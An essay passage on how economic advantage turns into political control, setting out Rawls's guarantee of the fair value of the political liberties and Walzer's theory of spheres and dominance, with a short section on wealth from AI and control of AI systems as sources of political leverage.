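# When economic advantage becomes political control: Rawls, Walzer and the case of AI

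## What does it mean to turn economic advantage into political control?

Modern democracies give every adult citizen the same political rights but let citizens hold very different amounts of wealth. Critics have long argued that when wealth is very unequal, equal political rights are *merely formal*, meaning they exist in law but are of little use in practice.

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose theory of justice is one of the two examined here, attributed the argument to radical democrats and socialists, including Karl Marx, and thought that a liberal theory had to answer it. They argue that the law gives all citizens the same share in government on paper, because everyone may vote, run for office and join a party. But people with far more wealth and standing than others usually come to control political life and pass laws that serve their own interests. A poor citizen keeps her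 rights but gets little from them. Whether the rich usually do control legislation is a question of fact, and the argument would be much weaker if they did not.

*The Wealth-Power Nexus*, by Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, recounts that monarchs and republicans alike once took it for granted that wealth and power go together. In the tenth century, after a series of bad winters, a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to wealthy nobles. He presented the law as protection for the poor, but he probably wanted to keep land away from aristocrats who might challenge him. In the city republics of Greece, Rome and medieval Italy, people widely assumed that political power would stay dispersed only if property was dispersed too, so some cities redistributed land or restricted its transfer. Aristotle and Machiavelli were fairly pessimistic about such measures.

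European liberals hoped to separate economic advantage from political power. The historian Rafe Blaufarb describes the French Revolution as a "great demarcation" between property and public power. Yet liberals also worried that poor voters would expropriate the rich, and this worry served to justify property qualifications for voting, which linked property to political power again. When the qualifications were abolished in the twentieth century, no widespread expropriation followed. Marx saw the separation of politics from the economy as a contradiction that a better society would overcome by putting the economy under democratic rule. High taxes and relatively equal incomes quietened the dispute in rich countries after the Second World War, and Bennett and colleagues attribute its return to some forty years of growing inequality. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign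 Policy*, argues that concentrated wealth and power threaten constitutional democracy from within and also corrupt its foreign relations.

### Conversion, its targets and its routes

*Conversion* means using an advantage in one area of life, such as wealth, to gain another, such as political power. This assumes that the two advantages are distinct to begin with, which not everyone accepts. Bennett and colleagues describe three views of power inside a market. Libertarians find it only where there is force or fraud. Many economists find it where a seller or buyer can move prices. On a radical view, property is itself a kind of power, so unequal property already amounts to unequal power. If the radical view is right, there is little to convert, because the rich already have power. Rawls and Michael Walzer both need the distinction, because each would let some people be richer than others and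 still deny them a larger say in government.

Political control is also narrower than power in general. An employer who can dismiss a worker has power over her without influencing the state. Bennett and colleagues call this "power in the economy" and distinguish it from "wealth in the state", where private wealth captures public policy. Turning economic advantage into political control is the second kind, though the two can reinforce each other. A company may lobby for an unfair advantage, use it to increase its market power, and spend the proceeds on more lobbying.

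The most obvious political targets for a rich person or company are votes and offices. Bennett and colleagues recall that Donald Trump, as a candidate, said his fortune made him more trustworthy than opponents who depended on corporate backers. He was conceding that backers expect something for their money. But his remedy, a candidate rich enough to do without backers, still leaves wealth as a route to office.

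A company can also use its wealth to influence the content of law without changing who holds office. Walmart, the American retailer, spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying over roughly the decade to 2022, according to figures that Bennett and colleagues cite. It lobbied against a rise in the federal minimum wage and in favour of food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor Americans buy food. Shoppers spend about $13 billion in food stamps at Walmart, and a significant part of that comes from the company's own employees. Even $8 million is less than a tenth of one percent of that revenue. This gives the company a reason to lobby, but it does not establish that the lobbying is what keeps the programme in place.

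Economic advantage can also give someone influence over public opinion. Suppose a property developer buys a town's only newspaper and stops sending a reporter to planning meetings. Residents who never hear of a disputed building permit will not vote on it or complain about it, and the developer does not need to persuade any councillors. This influence is harder to observe than influence over the other two targets, because its effect is largely that people do not think about certain issues.

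The routes to these targets differ in how explicit the exchange is. The simplest is a *direct purchase*, such as when a contractor pays an official for a permit. Both know what the money is for, and nearly every legal system treats the deal as a crime.

More often the purchase is *indirect*. Campaign money, lobbying and media ownership all involve spending on things lawful in themselves, such as advertisements, staff, a meeting or a newspaper, that make a political outcome more likely without anyone having to promise anything. This makes indirect purchase hard to distinguish from ordinary political participation, because citizens' groups also buy advertisements and ask for meetings. The spender may also have aims other than making money. Bennett and colleagues place a company that lobbies for subsidies on the same spectrum as a billionaire who donates to abortion campaigners. The billionaire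 may end up poorer, but has still used wealth to gain a say that other citizens lack.

*Leverage* requires no payment. It arises when others depend on something that a person or company controls. A factory owner may announce that the plant will close if a bill passes. Leverage can also work without an announcement. For example, ministers planning a new tax may realise that investors could move their capital abroad, and reduce the tax before anyone makes a threat. Bennett and colleagues call such effects "emergent", because economic forces can shape a political outcome without anyone intending it. These effects fit awkwardly with the definition of conversion as *using* an advantage, since perhaps nobody has used one here, even though the ministers gave way. Bennett and colleagues also call it emergent when social classes take part in politics at different rates, which involves neither a purchase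 nor leverage. So wealth and political influence can also coincide in ways that the three routes do not cover.

### Wealth from AI and control of AI

An *AI advantage* can take two forms. One is wealth earned from AI, for instance by founding, running or owning shares in an AI company. The amounts may be unusual, but people can spend this wealth on political advertisements and lobbyists just as they could spend a fortune made in groceries.

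The other form is control of capable AI systems, meaning the ability to decide what the systems do, who may use them and on what terms. Someone with this control may not need to buy political influence. One reason is that money is useful in politics largely because it gets other people to work. A donor's money pays researchers, speechwriters, lobbyists and canvassers, each of whom can refuse the job, quit or leak to the press. A person who controls a system that can do the same work hires fewer people, so fewer people can refuse.

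The remaining reason is dependence. If a ministry, party or newsroom comes to rely on an AI system for its daily work, whoever controls the system can alter, restrict or withdraw it. That ability is leverage in the sense just given, even if no one pays anyone.

Both reasons depend on how much of the work the systems can do, how easily users can switch to a rival, and whether one person or company controls a system alone or answers to others. The two forms of AI advantage also tend to go together, because capable systems cost a great deal to build and earn money once built. The distinction still matters because a rule that limits political spending applies to the wealth and may miss the capability altogether. *AI and Political Theory*, a survey chapter from May 2026, covers work on justice, democracy and rights and raises the question of which basic assumptions of existing theories may need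 rethinking. The assumption that economic advantage enters politics as money is a reasonable candidate.

### Rawls's question

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles should govern the main institutions of a society whose members regard one another as free and equal and cooperate over their whole lives. He imagined people choosing these principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or values, so that nobody could choose principles to favour themselves. Rawls called the resulting theory *justice as fairness*, and it consists of two principles.

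The first concerns liberty. González Ricoy (2009), in *Rawls y la cláusula del valor equitativo de las libertades políticas*, gives the 1971 wording, by which each person has an equal right to the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties that is compatible with a similar system for everyone. Rawls later replaced "most extensive" with "fully adequate". The basic liberties fall into four groups:

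- liberty of conscience and of association
- the freedom and integrity of the person
- the rights that belong to the rule of law
- the political liberties, which are the rights to vote, stand for office and take part in politics

Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include freedom of contract in the laissez-faire sense. A government that follows Rawls may therefore regulate contracts without infringing a basic liberty.

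The second principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. First, they must attach to offices and positions open to all under *fair equality of opportunity*, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. Second, they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society, a condition called the *difference principle*.

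Rawls ranked these requirements in *lexical* order, the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The liberty principle comes before the principle on inequalities, and fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle. If a reform doubled the incomes of the poorest citizens but took the vote from one citizen in ten, it would violate the liberty principle, and the higher incomes could not justify it.

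The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine that a society can choose among three economic arrangements, all of which respect the basic liberties and fair opportunity:

| Arrangement | Holdings of the worst off | Holdings of the best off |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate inequality | 30 | 100 |
| Extreme inequality | 31 | 5,000 |

Taken alone, the difference principle selects extreme inequality, because the worst off have 31 there and less under either alternative. The principle ignores the size of the gap. Critics in Marx's tradition were understandably not reassured, since people who hold 5,000 can spend a little of it on getting the laws they want. Rawls replied by guaranteeing the *fair value* of the political liberties, which means that equally gifted and motivated citizens should have roughly equal chances of political influence, whatever their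 class. González Ricoy argues that this guarantee allows Rawls to escape the charge of offering merely formal liberties.

### Walzer's question

Michael Walzer is an American political theorist who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and edited the social-democratic magazine *Dissent* from 1975 to 2013. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, ranks his *Spheres of Justice* (1983) as the most important social-democratic counterpoint to both Rawls's book and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the classic statement of libertarianism.

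Walzer thought that Rawls was wrong to start by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they were. He started with what particular goods mean to the people who create and share them, and asked who ought to receive each good given that meaning. Medical care, for example, should go to the sick. Affection is a good reason for choosing a partner, but it is nepotism when an official fills a public post for that reason.

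Walzer wanted to end domination, the power of some people over others, and he hoped for a society with "no more bowing and scraping". He did not want everyone to own the same amount, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books contrasted him with egalitarians of a "simpler" kind, whose aim is to even out people's circumstances taken as a whole. He traced domination to what he called the *dominance* of certain goods. A good such as money is dominant when having it lets people command many other goods. On this view, a rich man who buys a seat in the legislature does wrong even if he earned all his money honestly, because being rich is no reason for holding political power.

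Rawls and Walzer both object to buying political influence, but for different reasons. Rawls objects because it leaves other citizens with less than a fair chance of influence, and Walzer because political influence should not be for sale. Neither objection is enough to determine when influence becomes control. Walmart's lobbyists have some influence over the minimum wage, as do trade unions and voters, but a company would have far more power if no bill could pass without its consent.

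It is also unclear whether conversion is the right thing to stop. The problem might be letting anyone grow so rich in the first place. Or it might be any power that citizens cannot check, in which case it would matter little whether the holder bought that power or built it.

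## What does Rawls guarantee, and why only for the political liberties?

Rawls stated the fair-value guarantee most exactly in a late book, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Under this guarantee, "similarly gifted and motivated" citizens have roughly equal chances of influencing government policy and reaching positions of authority. Rawls had earlier put the same idea in terms of *worth* in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1982), a lecture later reprinted in *Political Liberalism*. The political liberties must be worth about the same to all citizens, or at least close enough that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold public office and influence political decisions.

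Rawls understood a liberty as a legal position in which the law entitles a citizen to do certain things and forbids others to interfere. The worth of the liberty is its usefulness to her, which depends on her income and other means. Poverty therefore lowers the worth of a liberty without taking the liberty away. Edmundson's *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production* gives the example of a citizen who owns a newspaper. Free speech is worth far more to her than to someone who has no time to read one, though both have the same legal right.

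Rawls accepted that most liberties will be worth more to some people than to others. A rich believer and a poor one have the same religious liberty, even if only the rich one can afford a distant pilgrimage. He defended this by arguing that the difference principle already gives the worst off as much income and wealth as any arrangement could, so their liberties are as useful to them as possible. He admitted that the distinction between a liberty and its worth is only a definition and settles nothing of substance. His substantive claim is that the political liberties, and only those, must also have roughly equal worth for everyone.

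### Equal chances, and for whom

The guarantee requires equal chances of political influence, but it allows influence to be unequal. Suppose two women in the same town are equally good at arguing and equally keen to sit on the council. One owns a chain of garages and the other drives a bus. If the garage owner is five times as likely to win a seat because she can pay for leaflets and take three months off work, the political liberties lack their fair value. If the driver's neighbour has no interest in politics and so has no influence, the guarantee is still met.

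Rawls did not think that everyone ought to be politically active. In the 1999 revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, he observed that in a well-governed state only a small fraction of people may devote much time to politics, and he expected that fraction to come more or less equally from all parts of society. This suggests a rough test. If nearly all candidates and party officials come from wealthy families, the guarantee has probably failed, even if nobody can show that a seat was bought. Edmundson adds the requirement that people who stay out of politics would have had roughly equal influence if they had gone in.

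The phrase "similarly gifted and motivated" could make the guarantee empty. If poor children leave school unable to speak in public and convinced that politics is not for them, few poor citizens will be as gifted and motivated as rich ones, and comparing only those few with their rich counterparts will not reveal the disadvantage. Edmundson therefore applies the guarantee at two levels. Citizens of different classes must have roughly equal chances of acquiring political skill and motivation, and those who acquire them must have roughly equal chances of influence and office. This reading seems right because fair equality of opportunity already requires similar prospects of education and culture for children of every class.

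Queralt and González-Ricoy, in *The Ballot and the Wallet*, also expect that skill and motivation would not vary with class in a just society. They take work by the political scientist Frederick Solt to show that people often disengage from politics because they see that their concerns go unaddressed. If so, low motivation among the poor may result from unequal influence, and using it to excuse that inequality would be circular.

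Natural talent is harder to deal with, because some people will be more eloquent than others under any institutions and so will have more influence. Queralt and González-Ricoy accept this, since a state could remove the difference only by restricting what eloquent people may say, which would damage another basic liberty. The guarantee also mentions class but not race or religion. Following the philosopher Thomas Pogge, Queralt and González-Ricoy explain that a just society might contain large inequalities of income but would not contain racial or religious ones. They would extend the guarantee to race and religion in societies that do have such inequalities.

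Rawls modelled the guarantee of fair value on fair equality of opportunity, and the two are easy to confuse. Queralt and González-Ricoy separate them by subject, assigning political positions to fair value and all other positions to fair opportunity. Rawls did not divide them so neatly, since he spoke of a fair chance at "public offices" when he explained fair opportunity. Two other differences are clearer. Fair value covers influence as well as positions, so it protects a voter who wants to change a law but not to hold office. It also belongs to the liberty principle, which ranks above fair opportunity, so a government may not accept unfair elections in order to make hiring fairer.

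### Was the guarantee already there in 1971?

Commentators disagree about when Rawls first included the guarantee of fair value in his theory. Edmundson writes that it was already present in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Queralt and González-Ricoy write that the book protects all the basic liberties only formally, and that Rawls later amended the liberty principle to include the guarantee.

Edmundson is right on the main point. In section 36 of the 1971 book, Rawls wrote that people similarly endowed and motivated should have roughly the same chance of attaining political authority, irrespective of class, which is almost his 2001 definition. The revised edition repeats the passage. In the same section, he required the constitution to take "compensating steps" to preserve fair value, such as keeping property widely distributed and funding political parties from taxes. This is all part of his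 account of the "principle of participation", his name for the liberty principle when it applies to the political process. So the liberty principle required fair value from the start. Queralt and González-Ricoy themselves quote a sentence from *A Theory of Justice* about equal political rights that "have their fair value".

They are right about the wording, however, since the 1971 formula does not mention fair value. In the 1982 lecture Rawls explicitly included the guarantee in the liberty principle, for the political liberties "and only these". He explained there that the idea had been important in the earlier book but that he had not developed it enough, so readers could easily miss its significance. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he wrote this guarantee into the statement of the principle as a proviso. Even the *Restatement* (2001) is inconsistent, because its formal statement of the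 principle omits the proviso but Rawls says about a hundred pages later that the principle includes it.

The dating affects how much inequality we take the 1971 theory to allow. Some readers took the book for a defence of welfare-state capitalism. Rawls later rejected that system, mainly because it does not secure the fair value of the political liberties.

### What priority rules out

Because fair value is part of the liberty principle, economic gains cannot compensate for its loss. Suppose a society can choose among three economies, all of which respect the other basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The last two columns give the chances that equally gifted and motivated citizens will ever hold political office.

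| Economy | Holdings of the worst off | Chance of office, born rich | Chance of office, born poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 10 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |
| Booming | 45 | 60 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Improved | 34 | 11 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

Under the difference principle alone, the booming economy would be best, because its worst off have 45. But Rawls ranks the liberty principle first, and the booming economy fails it because people born rich are sixty times as likely to hold office as equally able people born poor. It therefore ranks below even the plain economy, and would still do so if its worst off had 450. The difference principle then decides between the two remaining economies. The improved one is better, because its worst off have 34 rather than 30.

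The word "roughly" matters in this example because chances are slightly more equal in the plain economy than in the improved one. If Rawls had ranked economies by their exact degree of political equality, the plain economy would rank higher, and no increase in the incomes of the poor could justify even a tiny loss of equality. Since he asked only for chances that are roughly or sufficiently equal, fair value is a condition that an economy either meets or fails. Whether an economy meets it depends heavily on how much inequality "roughly" allows. Edmundson asks how anyone could measure political influence objectively, given that Rawls wanted such high-priority matters to be free of ordinary political controversy. Rawls thought citizens could more or less see from a constitution, and from how it works in practice, whether it secured the essentials. That is plausible for the right to vote, but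 much less so for a comparison of chances.

The priority of liberty allows adjusting one basic liberty to protect another, so Rawls could accept some limits on campaign spending. He also assumed reasonably favourable conditions for this priority. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, takes this to mean that an undemocratic government might be permissible if citizens were starving and only a benevolent dictator could feed them. The exception is probably narrow, since Rawls denied that the priority of liberty presupposes a high level of wealth.

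Fair value and fair opportunity take priority over the difference principle, and Rawls expected them to limit the gap between rich and poor, which the difference principle does not itself limit. But in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, John Davenport (1996) argues that adding a fair-value clause leaves serious difficulties and would require comparatively little reform in civil society, such as measures to empower the poor. How much reform the clause requires depends on how far rules can keep fortunes out of politics, which cannot be determined from the clause itself.

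### Limited space

Rawls gave this protection to politics, but not to religion or travel, because he thought the political process was like a public facility with limited space. Without a guarantee, people with greater means can combine and exclude those who have less. A legislature has a fixed number of seats, a minister has limited time, and only one side wins a vote. Political influence is therefore a *positional good*, one whose worth to each person depends on how much of it others have. Queralt and González-Ricoy contrast it with pilgrimage. A believer's ability to travel does not become more valuable when other believers can't afford the trip, but citizens who can influence politics have more power when others are too poor to do so.

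The difference principle cannot solve this problem, because the holdings of the worst off, which it seeks to increase, can grow while the worth of their political liberties falls. Suppose that ten citizens compete for influence and that each one's share equals her political spending divided by everyone's spending. At first each spends 10 out of a total of 100, so each has 10 percent of the influence. Then the economy grows, and nine of them can spend 20 each while the tenth can spend 420. Total spending is now 600, so the tenth has 70 percent of the influence. Each of the nine has about 3 percent, a third of her earlier share, although she has twice as much money.

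The conclusion assumes only that one side's spending can reduce the influence the other side gets from its own. It does not assume that influence is proportional to spending, and in practice it isn't. Money may buy less and less as campaigns grow, and a well-organised party can win with little of it.

Another reason Rawls gave is that the political process determines the laws that regulate everything else. This helps with a puzzle that Edmundson raises. Rawls held that the political liberties in general have less value in themselves than liberties such as freedom of conscience, so it seems odd that they get the stronger guarantee. But they can also matter as a means of protecting other liberties, since even a believer who never thinks about politics depends on the legislature to leave her church alone.

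### Should other liberties have fair value too?

Rawls considered extending fair value to all the basic liberties and rejected the idea on three readings. If it means equal income and wealth for everyone, it is irrational, because society would lose the gains from efficiency and organisation. If it means a fixed bundle of goods for each citizen, it is superfluous, because the difference principle already does at least as well for the worst off. If it means giving people what their central interests require, it is socially divisive. Citizens who believe they have a religious duty to build cathedrals would receive more than those whose religious duties require little, which he expected to lead to religious conflict.

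These replies work well for religion but less well for some of the rights that belong to the rule of law, which are also on Rawls's list. If a tenant is in a dispute with a landlord who can afford much better lawyers, her right to a fair hearing loses worth as the landlord spends more, so it is positional, like political influence. Roughly equal legal representation would not require equal incomes or favour any religion. It would not be superfluous either, since a higher income does not help the tenant if the landlord's income rises faster. Limited space therefore does not separate the political liberties from the others as sharply as Rawls suggests when he limits the guarantee to them. Queralt and González-Ricoy claim only that political power is *more* competitive than most other goods.

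A similar objection concerns economic liberties. Someone who considers the freedom to start a business basic may object that it is worth little to a shopkeeper whose rival can sell at a loss for a year. Rawls could reply that his list of basic liberties includes a right to personal property but not a right to own a business, though this will not satisfy a critic who rejects the list. A better reply is that competition law and fair equality of opportunity already address the shopkeeper's problem. Rawls himself thought that guaranteeing the fair value of the political liberties was at least as important as keeping markets competitive.

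An asymmetry remains despite both objections. A legislature in which poor citizens have fair influence can fund legal aid or break up a monopoly, whereas fair courts and markets can do little about a legislature that the rich control. This is a good reason to secure the political liberties first, but it does not prove that no other liberty deserves similar protection, a claim Krishnamurthy explicitly leaves undefended.

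### Commitment, civic education and just laws

Queralt and González-Ricoy find four arguments for the guarantee in Rawls. One appeals to what he called the *strains of commitment*. People behind the veil of ignorance must be able to live by whatever principles they choose, so they should refuse any they might later find too hard to follow. Rawls used this argument mainly to defend liberty of conscience, since nobody could honestly promise to put up with religious persecution.

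Exclusion from voting may be just as hard to bear. Queralt and González-Ricoy mention the suffragettes and African-American civil rights activists, who risked their bodies and their freedom for the vote. But these campaigners lacked formal political equality. A citizen who has the vote but less influence than a millionaire might reasonably accept that in return for a higher income. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues, against another of the four arguments, that a single vote has a negligible effect in a large electorate. If he is right, she would be giving up little. Rawls could answer that what matters is what free and equal citizens need, whatever they happen to want. He would then have to explain why they need *equal* influence, which the strains of commitment do not explain.

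Rawls also thought, following John Stuart Mill, that political activity educates people, because a citizen who takes part has to weigh interests other than her own and defend her views by principles that others can accept. This develops her *sense of justice*, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The sense of justice is one of two "moral powers" that Rawls attributes to citizens. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth doing in life.

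Steven Wall, whose 2006 article is one of the main critiques of Rawls on this subject, replies that people also develop a sense of justice in families and workplaces. As Queralt and González-Ricoy report his view, people may develop it better there than in politics, where they deal with one another less personally. Harry Brighouse, who is largely sympathetic to Rawls, suggests that people may develop a better sense of justice if they suffer or observe mild injustices. His suggestion is speculative, but it exposes a gap in the argument, since practice in politics could be valuable to everyone without everyone having the same influence. For example, a member of a small party that never wins a seat gets as much practice in argument as a member of the governing party.

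In the lecture, Rawls argued that fair value belongs in the liberty principle mainly because it is essential for just legislation. People can use political power to protect themselves against laws that favour a few. He added that political inequality tends to grow, because those who gain an advantage can use the state's coercive powers to secure it. He denied that his argument rested on any idea of politics as the highest human activity, and thought that most citizens of a large modern state would care more about their other liberties.

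Wall doubts that just laws require fair value in all social circumstances, since citizens with equal influence may use it to take away a minority's rights. Rawls conceded a point that supports Wall when he discussed Mill's proposal to give extra votes to the better educated. Mill thought everyone would gain from this, much as passengers gain from letting a captain steer. Rawls required that any such inequality make the other liberties of those with fewer votes more secure, so that they could accept it. He allowed that plural voting might be perfectly just if Mill's assumptions held.

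In his objection about the single vote, Brennan argues that even if the political liberties improve legislation overall, they need not be valuable to each citizen who has them. This objection is weaker against fair value than against the importance of voting, because bus drivers as a group can lose a great deal when landlords write the rent laws, even if no single driver's vote would have changed the result. Queralt and González-Ricoy also object that the link between fair value and just laws is an empirical matter for social scientists. That is true, but it is no reason to think the link doesn't exist.

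Wall's doubt is more serious. An argument from just legislation supports fair value only where unequal influence leads to unjust laws. If the rich families who controlled a country happened to favour good schools and fair taxes, the argument would give other citizens no grounds to object, yet most people who dislike rule by the rich would still object.

### Self-respect

Rawls understood self-respect as both confidence in oneself as a full member of society and a secure sense that one's aims are worth pursuing. Without it, he thought, nothing may seem worth doing, so people behind the veil of ignorance would give up almost anything to avoid the social conditions that undermine it. He held that equal liberties, together with fair value and the difference principle, support self-respect better than any alternative. In a footnote he admitted that his 1971 discussion of political liberty and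 self-respect should have mentioned fair value.

Wall answers that equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth might be enough. He and Brennan suspect that unequal political influence humiliates people only because their society treats influence as a mark of status. If society stopped treating it that way, they argue, the humiliation could disappear. Rawls offers little to answer this objection. Queralt and González-Ricoy note that when he called a subordinate rank in public life humiliating, he was restating the claim he needed to prove.

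Krishnamurthy gives two reasons. The first concerns taking part in decisions. Each citizen has views about justice and the public good. Suppose that campaigns depend on private donations, so the views of the rich shape public life far more than those of the poor. If public funding is feasible, a society that keeps private funding treats the poor's judgement as less important. The second reason concerns the results of decisions when poor citizens keep losing. She imagines a country where the poor live mostly in one province, which gets many of the rubbish dumps and less money for its schools and roads. An arrangement that predictably leads to such results suggests that the interests of the poor deserve less concern.

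The reason based on results is weaker because, as Krishnamurthy concedes, it would fail if the greater influence of the rich served everyone's interests equally. The reason based on participation would still hold. Neither reason makes every inequality of power objectionable. A supreme court judge has more authority than other citizens, but this does not insult them, because she holds the post for her skills.

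Krishnamurthy also considers a caste society whose lowest members respect themselves because they believe they are equal in the eyes of God. Rawls had replied that the belief in a fixed natural order is false. She finds this reply unsatisfying because Rawls respected religious belief. She argues instead that a *proper* sense of self-respect, for free and equal citizens, includes valuing their own part in political judgement. This protects the argument only by building political standing into the definition of self-respect, which Wall could reject.

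Edmundson argues more briefly that if equal citizenship secures self-respect, then the less advantaged can rightly resent a policy by which a government knowingly undermines the fair value of the political liberties, as an attack on their self-respect. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Brudney, he adds that such a policy shows a lack of concern as well as a lack of respect. A government can treat its poorer citizens as second class through indifference, even if it doesn't despise them.

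Queralt and González-Ricoy try to make the argument independent of what people happen to believe. They start from two duties that citizens owe one another: to respect each other's conception of the good, and to justify their political positions to those affected. They then ask what happens to these duties when wealth decides who has influence. Part of their answer concerns the public message, as Krishnamurthy's does. The rest concerns the kind of power at stake, which has four features:

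- It is pervasive, because it reaches security, schooling, health care and family life.
- It is final, because the law overrides the rules of firms, churches and clubs.
- It is coercive, because the state may permissibly use physical force.
- It is hard to escape, because emigration is costly and ends under another state.

Rich citizens who control such power can impose their will on poorer citizens without having to persuade anyone or give reasons. By contrast, when a minority loses a vote after open argument, the majority has had to be persuaded and might be persuaded otherwise next time. This answers Brennan and Wall fairly well, because even if a society stopped regarding unequal influence as an insult, its laws would still be coercive and hard to escape.

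Christian Schemmel, another critic, argues that poor citizens can keep their self-respect by protesting together against the injustice. Queralt and González-Ricoy reply that those who control the law can ban the unions and associations in which people find that support. They also respond to the objection that a state could remove the inequality by taking the vote from everyone, answering that somebody would still have to make the decisions and would have power over everyone else.

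One step in Queralt and González-Ricoy's argument remains doubtful. They write that the wealthy then "have reason" not to justify themselves to the poor. In the ordinary sense, this means that the wealthy no longer need to, since they can win without persuading anyone. It does not follow that the poor have a reason to doubt their own worth. They might more sensibly conclude that the rich are behaving badly. Queralt and González-Ricoy stress that their account is about moral reasons, not how people feel, but this makes the missing step more important. The argument may be stronger if it drops the appeal to self-respect and holds that it is objectionable in itself for some people to have coercive and inescapable power over others merely because they are richer.

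Even so, this is the strongest of the four arguments. It explains why influence over the state differs from the ability to go on pilgrimage, and it still applies when the rich rule well. But it supports less than Rawls guaranteed. Objecting to being subject to the will of the rich means objecting to large and lasting inequalities of influence. This does not obviously require equal chances for everyone with the same gifts and motivation, since a small advantage for the garage owner over the bus driver might not subordinate anyone. The argument also doesn't explain why wealth is a worse source of power than talent, since a law passed by a brilliant speaker's faction is just as coercive and hard to escape.

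Lexical priority also remains unproved. Krishnamurthy says she will not defend it, and Queralt and González-Ricoy claim only that citizens cannot *fully* secure their self-respect without fair value. They allow that a citizen with little political power may have more reason for self-respect, all things considered, than a powerful one, since self-respect has other supports. If so, a poor citizen could ask why a large rise in her income should never make up for a modest loss of influence. Rawls's phrase "at almost any cost" allows exceptions, and a strict priority needs an argument that covers those too.

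## Why does Walzer object to one good buying another?

Rawls does not explain why wealth is a worse source of political power than talent, but Michael Walzer offers an explanation in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Democratic citizens settle disputes by argument, so they can recognise that someone who argues well has a claim to get her way. She may not use force, pull rank or hand out money. Walzer thought that similar limits apply in churches, hospitals and schools, and he built a general theory to explain them.

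### From meanings to spheres

Walzer's theory starts with goods, which include offices, honours and love as well as things sold in shops. People in a society create goods together and give them meanings before anyone distributes them. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or something a host offers a guest. If a god demanded that people burn their bread, even its use as food might not come first. Reiner explains that Walzer rejected Rawls's "primary goods", a short list of things that everyone needs whatever their aims, because goods have such varied meanings.

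Walzer then claimed that the meaning of a good determines who should receive it. He considered free exchange, desert and need as criteria, and found that each suits only some goods. A prize should go to whoever deserves it and medicine to whoever needs it, but a hat may go to anyone who can pay for it.

From this he concluded that goods with different meanings belong in separate *spheres*, areas of social life that each have their own reasons for distributing things. Simony, the sale of church office, confuses two spheres. Christians understand a bishop's office as service to God and the faithful, so a bishop should be chosen for qualities such as piety and learning. Even if a merchant earned his money honestly and becomes a good bishop, selling him the post is wrong, because paying for that kind of office is no reason to hold it. Walzer added that the boundary also protects the market, where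 piety should bring no advantage, so a baker should sell to heretics as readily as to believers.

Walzer did not think the spheres could ever be completely separate. What happens in one always affects the others, so he asked only for relative autonomy.

### Dominance and monopoly

Walzer distinguished dominance from monopoly. A good is dominant if having it lets people command other goods. A person or group has a monopoly of a good if they hold it against all rivals. The two often occur together, but either can exist without the other. If one family owned every painting by Vermeer and got only pleasure from them, it would have a monopoly of a good that is not dominant. If everything were for sale and everyone had the same amount of money, money would be dominant but nobody would monopolise it.

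Walzer lists physical strength, family reputation, religious and political office, land, capital and technical knowledge among the goods that have been dominant at one time or another. In a capitalist society, people readily convert capital into prestige and power, and in a technocracy they do the same with technical knowledge. His theory can therefore apply to control of AI systems even where no money changes hands, and later writers have used it to accuse technology firms of "sphere transgressions". Technical knowledge is an imperfect match for control of AI, though, because the owner of an AI company may control a system without knowing much about how it works.

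Walzer identified three complaints that people make about a dominant good. The first, against monopoly, is that too few people have it and others should get a share. The second, against dominance, is that having it should not bring so many other goods. The third is that it should be replaced by a good that the people complaining hold themselves, as when an educated middle class demands that talent replace noble birth. Walzer spent little time on this third complaint because meeting it would only put a new group in the old one's position. He thought that most egalitarians had attacked monopoly when they should have attacked dominance.

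### Why equal money would not last

To show why, Walzer imagined a regime of *simple equality*, in which everything is for sale and every citizen has the same amount of money. Some people would save and others would spend, so some would soon have more than others. A law would have to restore equality from time to time, like the ancient Hebrew law that cancelled debts every seven years.

Suppose the law works. Some parents now spend their money on schooling and others don't, and the children who go to school do better. The public therefore demands schools for everyone. Once money no longer decides who gets an education, success in school depends on talent, upbringing and skill at passing examinations. Education then replaces money as the dominant good, because those who succeed use their certificates to claim the best offices and the highest incomes.

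A government could respond by limiting what talented people may gain, and Walzer interpreted Rawls's difference principle as a limit of this kind. But the state must then be strong enough to enforce the limit and break up each new monopoly as it forms. Groups will compete to control a state that powerful so that they can secure everything else, unless its own officials take it over first.

Walzer considered political power the most dangerous good in human history, and probably the most important. He therefore wanted constitutional checks and a wide distribution of power. But he worried that a democratic government might be too weak to deal with plutocrats, bureaucrats and technocrats.

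Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, objects that Walzer makes simple equality look worse than it needs to by assuming that everything is for sale. Egalitarians can equalise money and still forbid the sale of votes and jury verdicts. They can also tolerate small differences in income and weigh equality against other values, which would reduce the policing required. These replies weaken Walzer's argument considerably. He showed that equalising one good does not equalise the rest, but equalising money could still be part of a wider programme.

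It is also unclear whether Walzer's own proposal would need a weaker state. He expected ordinary people to defend the boundaries largely by themselves, each in the area they know, as nurses might refuse to let a rich patient jump the queue. Arneson finds no theory behind this hope. He points out that spheres overlap, as when health care is both a commodity and a response to need, and that people regularly ask the state to settle the resulting disputes. Politics seems the hardest case because officials must enforce the ban on buying officials, so a rich person who has already bought some of them is well placed to weaken it.

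### The rule and the exchanges it blocks

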